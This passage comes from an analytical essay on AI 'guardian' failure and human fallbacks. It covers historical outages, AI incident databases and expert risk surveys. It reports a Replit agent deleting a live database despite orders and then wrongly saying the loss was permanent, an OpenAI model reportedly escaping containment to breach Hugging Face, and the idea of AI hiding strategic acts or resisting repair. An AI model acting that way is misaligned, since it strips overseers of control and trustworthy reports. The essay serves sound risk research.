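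Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which parts of a network. They constantly copied one another's data, so the company could survive the loss of a few, but the NotPetya malware wiped almost all of them at once. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived. According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired*, staff carried its data to England by hand because the connection was too slow to send it. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and that manual work had kept the fall in shipping volume to about 20%. The attack cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million.

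A human backup can work against malice. The people who released NotPetya wanted to do damage, but the software spread by itself and did not adapt to the recovery. It could not discover that a copy survived in Ghana, and nobody went after the courier. In Wiener's terms, the weapon behaved like the Augustinian devil even though the malice behind it was Manichaean. An attacker who had watched the recovery could have reinfected the new machines or destroyed the last copy. This suggests that a backup's value depends less on whether anyone intends harm than on whether the threat responds to what people do.

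### What the recoveries depended on

| Case | Fault | What people could fall back on | Time to recover | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Clock error that grew with running time | A restart, which nobody told the crew they needed | Restart: 60–90 seconds; new software: one day too late | 28 dead |
| Missile warnings, 1979–83 | Test data, a faulty chip, probably sunlight on clouds | Other sensors and officers' judgement | Minutes | No deaths |
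| Air France 447, 2009 | Blocked airspeed probes | Manual flying, unpractised at high altitude | Displays: about a minute; crew: never | 228 dead |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Update asked for a missing input | Restarts and repair by hand | Hours for most hospital services, days for some | Disrupted hospitals, flights and banks |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Oversized file | An older copy of the file | About three hours for most traffic | Websites unavailable |
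| Maersk, 2017 (attack) | Software that destroyed data | One disconnected server and manual work | About ten days | $250–300 million |

In all six cases, people could recover only if

detection + diagnosis + repair < recovery window,

where each term on the left is a length of time. Cloudflare's engineers had a generous window, because an afternoon without certain websites is expensive but rarely fatal. They could afford to spend two hours on the wrong explanation. The pilots over the Atlantic had less than a minute before the aircraft stalled, and not much longer in which to recover from the stall.

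Diagnosis was often the slowest part of the response. At Cloudflare it took longer than the repair, and at Dhahran the diagnosis never reached the people who could have acted on it. Independent instruments speed up diagnosis, as the Israeli recorders and NORAD's radars did.

A good copy shortens the repair and can make a complete diagnosis unnecessary. Restarting the Patriot would have cleared its fault, and anyone could have done that without knowing about binary fractions. Cloudflare reduced the damage to some services by switching them to an earlier version of its software half an hour before it was confident of the cause. But a copy is useful only if the fault cannot reach it. Maersk's domain controllers backed one another up, but a single program attacked all of them except one, which an accident had put out of reach. A guardian's designers could isolate copies deliberately by keeping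 several disconnected and updating them on different dates.

Practice saves time only if it covers the task that the failure creates. The copilots had flown thousands of hours, but almost none of that time prepared them for the critical minute. The hospital informaticists had much less technical training than a specialist, but they had worked in the relevant settings and with the relevant people.

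People can also extend the time available for recovery. Maersk's staff gained time by moving cargo without their usual systems, and ECU Health's nurses used mobile phones to give medicines when nearby computers had crashed. Stored food would likewise give people more time to repair a guardian.

### People who understood their machines

These cases show how human fallbacks work, but they are a poor guide to how likely one is to succeed after a superintelligent guardian fails. In every case, people had designed the system and could examine its parts. GAO checked the Army's correction by doing the arithmetic itself, and CrowdStrike's engineers could identify the exact missing input. The machines were faster than people at a few narrow tasks and far less capable at everything else. Engineers trying to repair a guardian might understand very little of its design.

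Six well-documented cases are not a basis for estimating a failure rate either, because they are famous for being dramatic, and nobody knows how many similar faults people corrected before any damage occurred. None of the failed systems acted to prevent its own repair, though an AI Nanny might.

Restarting a machine or restoring an old copy requires less understanding than repairing it, so these methods are the most likely to work on a guardian. The difficulty would be confirming that they had worked. Cloudflare's engineers knew within minutes that the old file worked, because the websites came back. People who had restarted a guardian would soon see whether the trains were running, but they might not learn whether it still protected them from an engineered plague until one occurred, perhaps years later.

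## Incident records and expert estimates of how common each failure is

Six famous failures are too few to show how often AI systems malfunction and how often they work against people, but larger collections of evidence might. Researchers have catalogued the AI risks that other writers describe, kept databases of real incidents, and asked hundreds of experts what they expect. However, nobody designed these sources to compare malfunctions with hostile strategies, and the numbers are easy to misread.

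### A catalogue of worries

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI. The team coded each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the AI goes into use. A risk counts as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the harm is unexpected. About 1,480 of the descriptions were clear enough to code.

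The documents attribute 42% of these risks to AI systems and 38% to people, and they attribute the rest to both or leave the cause unclear. They describe 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The intention often belongs to a person, so these equal shares don't show that AI strategy and malfunction are equally common. For example, a criminal's use of AI to imitate somebody's voice is an intentional risk, but the AI has no strategy. From these totals alone, the share of risks that are both intentional and caused by an AI could be anything from zero to 35%.

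Even an exact figure would only measure how often people write about a danger. Ten documents that mention the same danger count ten times, whether or not it has ever occurred. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture how likely or severe each risk is. Only 7% of the documents discuss risks from several AIs interacting, while over 75% discuss safety failures of some kind. A guardian that split into conflicting parts would belong to the less discussed category, but that doesn't make a split improbable.

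The coding is also poorly suited to the failures that matter most here. Suppose a programmer's mistake reverses the sign of a guardian's goal before the guardian goes into use. The mistake is human and unintentional, but the harm comes later, from an AI that competently pursues the reversed goal. Each risk gets only one code for cause and one for intent, so a coder would have to choose between the mistake and its result. Slattery and colleagues accept that dividing risks between humans and AIs simplifies cases that involve both.

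### Databases of incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* lists 233 incidents from the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The AI Incident Tracker, a related project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers over 1,400 incidents, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

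Many of these incidents are not the kind of AI failure that matters for a guardian. When somebody makes a fake video of a politician, the software has done what its user wanted. The databases also record only failures, not the time at risk, so their totals don't give a hazard rate. If the use of AI had tripled in the year when incidents rose by 56%, the rate of incidents per use would have fallen by almost half.

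The greater difficulty is that an AI with a good strategy for acting against people would leave no report. Suppose somebody read all 1,400 entries and found no case of an AI carrying out such a plan. If the entries were a random sample of everything that had gone wrong, the true share of such cases would very probably be below about 0.2%. But an incident enters the database only after somebody notices it and describes it in public, so the database might miss a system that hides what it is doing more easily than a chatbot that writes nonsense.

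Let *M* be the true number of malfunctions and *S* the true number of strategic acts, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that each kind gets recorded. The share of strategic acts in the database is then

*bS* / (*aM* + *bS*).

Suppose that there are 1,000 malfunctions and 100 strategic acts, and that people record half of the malfunctions but only 2% of the strategic acts. The database will contain 500 malfunctions and two strategic acts. Strategic acts will appear to make up 0.4% of the failures when they really make up about 9%. These numbers are invented, and the problem is that nobody knows what share of strategic acts people actually record.

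### Incidents that are hard to classify

Individual cases are more informative than totals, especially when the company running the system has explained what went wrong. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced this to three overlapping bugs in the hardware and software that run the models. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

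This was a partial failure that degraded Claude's competence but left its goals intact. It was slow to diagnose because Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly since Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and because the bugs produced different symptoms on different machines. Some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening the models to save money, which it denied. A guardian with a similar fault might pass its routine tests while people argued about whether anything was wrong, and some would probably suspect a plot.

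On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In its apology, xAI blamed an update to the code that fed instructions to Grok, not the language model itself. For 16 hours, Grok had operated under old instructions to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. It followed these at the expense of its other values, so it repeated the extremism in posts it answered. xAI removed the instructions.

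The Grok incident was a partial failure. The earlier table of goals and competence would seem to make Grok a coherent adversary, because its goals had changed and it still wrote fluently. But like the models that became hostile after training on insecure code, Grok expressed hostility without pursuing it. It had no aim that lasted from one reply to the next, and it did nothing to keep its instructions when the company deleted them. The same fault in a guardian that could plan for years might well produce an adversary. The incident also shows that a few badly chosen sentences can redirect a system without damaging its abilities.

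A third case looked more like sabotage. Also in July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives after Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that the deletion could not be undone, but he was able to restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

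The agent did not interfere when Lemkin tried the restoration, and it had nothing obvious to gain from the loss. An adversary would also have had every reason to claim that the backup was useless, but the agent more likely made a reckless mistake and then guessed wrong about how to repair it. By the working test proposed earlier, this was a partial failure. One restoration without interference is weak evidence, though, and the most useful lesson is that people should try a backup even if the failed machine has told them it won't work.

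The most worrying case is from July 2026. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions news of an OpenAI model "breaking containment" and breaching Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A model that breaks into another company's systems is competent, so a breakdown like Claude's is an unlikely explanation. But a breach alone doesn't show that the model has a lasting aim opposed to people. A model might break in while following an assigned task too literally, or to escape supervision. Telling these apart would require a record of the model's goal and of what it did when people tried to stop it. An incident database could classify the event as a security breach and leave that question open.

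Three of these four cases were probably partial failures, and the fourth is uncertain. The cases were chosen for variety, so this ratio doesn't show how common partial failures are. The uncertain case is the most recent and involved the most capable system, which is consistent with the fear that partial failures will make up a smaller share of all failures as AI improves.

### What 272 experts expect

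Surveys avoid the problem of missing reports because researchers can ask about events that haven't happened. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Except when choosing their top concerns, the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about.

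According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts rated each of 24 risks by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts who foresaw several types of harm had to use the most severe level among them. Each expert divided the points twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

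Two of the 24 risks roughly correspond to a hostile AI and a malfunctioning one. The first is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The second is a lack of capability or robustness, meaning that a system fails to perform reliably as conditions change.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
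| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | above 5% | 5–10% |

In the study, no risk fell below 5% with safeguards, and only five stayed above 10%. Robustness was not among those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%. Experts therefore thought unreliable AI was at most about four percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI with its own goals, and perhaps slightly more likely.

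If AI with its own goals has a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe and unreliable AI has a 5% to 10% chance, breakdowns would account for between 36% and 53% of the combined risk, though this calculation is tentative. At any share in that range, partial failures would account for more than nine-tenths of the backup's value in the earlier example.

Combining these figures is not valid, however. MIT Sloan warns against it because the categories overlap and the underlying events may affect one another. The category for an AI "pursuing its own goals" includes a system that has only learned to cheat on its training task and might never plan anything against anyone. The highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures. An expert who feared a hostile superintelligence could have reflected some of that fear in the rating for either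 category.

There are also some reasons to doubt the absolute numbers. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The experts also disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

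The experts' written comments show that they disagreed because they had different kinds of failure in mind when commenting on the same risk. One expected a coherent adversary, a misaligned AI that would stay undetected during a critical period and then carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure. Another expected something closer to a collection of partial failures, with no single superintelligence by 2030 but a growing number of narrow systems, each optimising something like profit or the running of a power grid, whose many small misalignments would do real but limited damage.

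Some comments come closer to the situation of people who depend on a guardian. One expert thought that fragile AI could cause a catastrophe if it supported critical national infrastructure with no fallback. Another, writing about millions of interacting agents, feared that people would depend on them too much to "just turn it off" and find the fault. Both saw the danger in a fault combined with dependence, without assuming that the AI had a plan. The study has no score for this combination.

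### An earlier survey with a better question

In a smaller, earlier survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The 75 who replied estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. This form of question is more suitable because the answers are the same kind of quantity as *p*ᵢ in the formula for a backup's value.

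The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligence and both halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which systems first drift towards measurable but mistaken targets and then seek influence. They also included war, deliberate misuse and a category for everything else. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

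The drift towards mistaken targets resembles a slowly degrading guardian, but the list had no option for one that stopped working, so a respondent who thought that likely could only have put it under "other". The answers are also more than five years old, and much of the evidence about how AI systems fail has appeared since then.

### Why today's systems are a poor sample

A low rate of strategic opposition among current AI systems might only mean that they are too weak for it. A guardian would not have that limitation, because nobody would entrust humanity's protection to a system too weak to do serious harm. A clean record for current models would therefore give very little reassurance about a guardian.

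Greater capability should also reduce ordinary malfunctions, so present counts may overstate how often a guardian would break down. The counts leave out concealed strategies too. For both reasons, a forecast based on them would probably overestimate the share of a guardian's failures that are breakdowns, though no one knows by how much.

Incident counts also ignore severity. Databases count a garbled answer and a breached company as one incident each, but people need a backup only when a failure is disabling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guardian has 1,000 malfunctions for every strategic act, and that one malfunction in 10,000 is disabling, compared with one strategic act in ten. Malfunctions would then make up 99.9% of the incident record but only half of the disabling failures. The guardian's engineers could truthfully report that nearly everything that had gone wrong was a harmless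 bug, but people would learn almost nothing from this about whether their backup would be useful.

The failures in the record also happened while people could still manage without the systems that failed. Claude's users could wait or switch to a competitor, and Lemkin had an intact copy of the data. Even the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures left most of the world's equipment running. The same bug would do far more harm after an AI had spent decades running farms and watching for plagues. The experts in the Delphi study looked ahead only to 2030, and nobody asked them what would happen if an AI failed after it had become humanity's protector.

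There appears to be no published estimate of how likely a guardian AI is to fail, or of how often it would malfunction rather than turn hostile. Turchin and Denkenberger, who describe a halted guardian in the most detail, give no number. A survey could at least collect some informed guesses by adapting the question that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked. It could ask experts to suppose that a guardian had protected people for fifty years and then failed, and to estimate how likely it was to have halted, degraded, split apart or turned against them. It should also ask how much time people would have to respond in each case, because a malfunction that kills everyone within a day leaves no time to use a backup.
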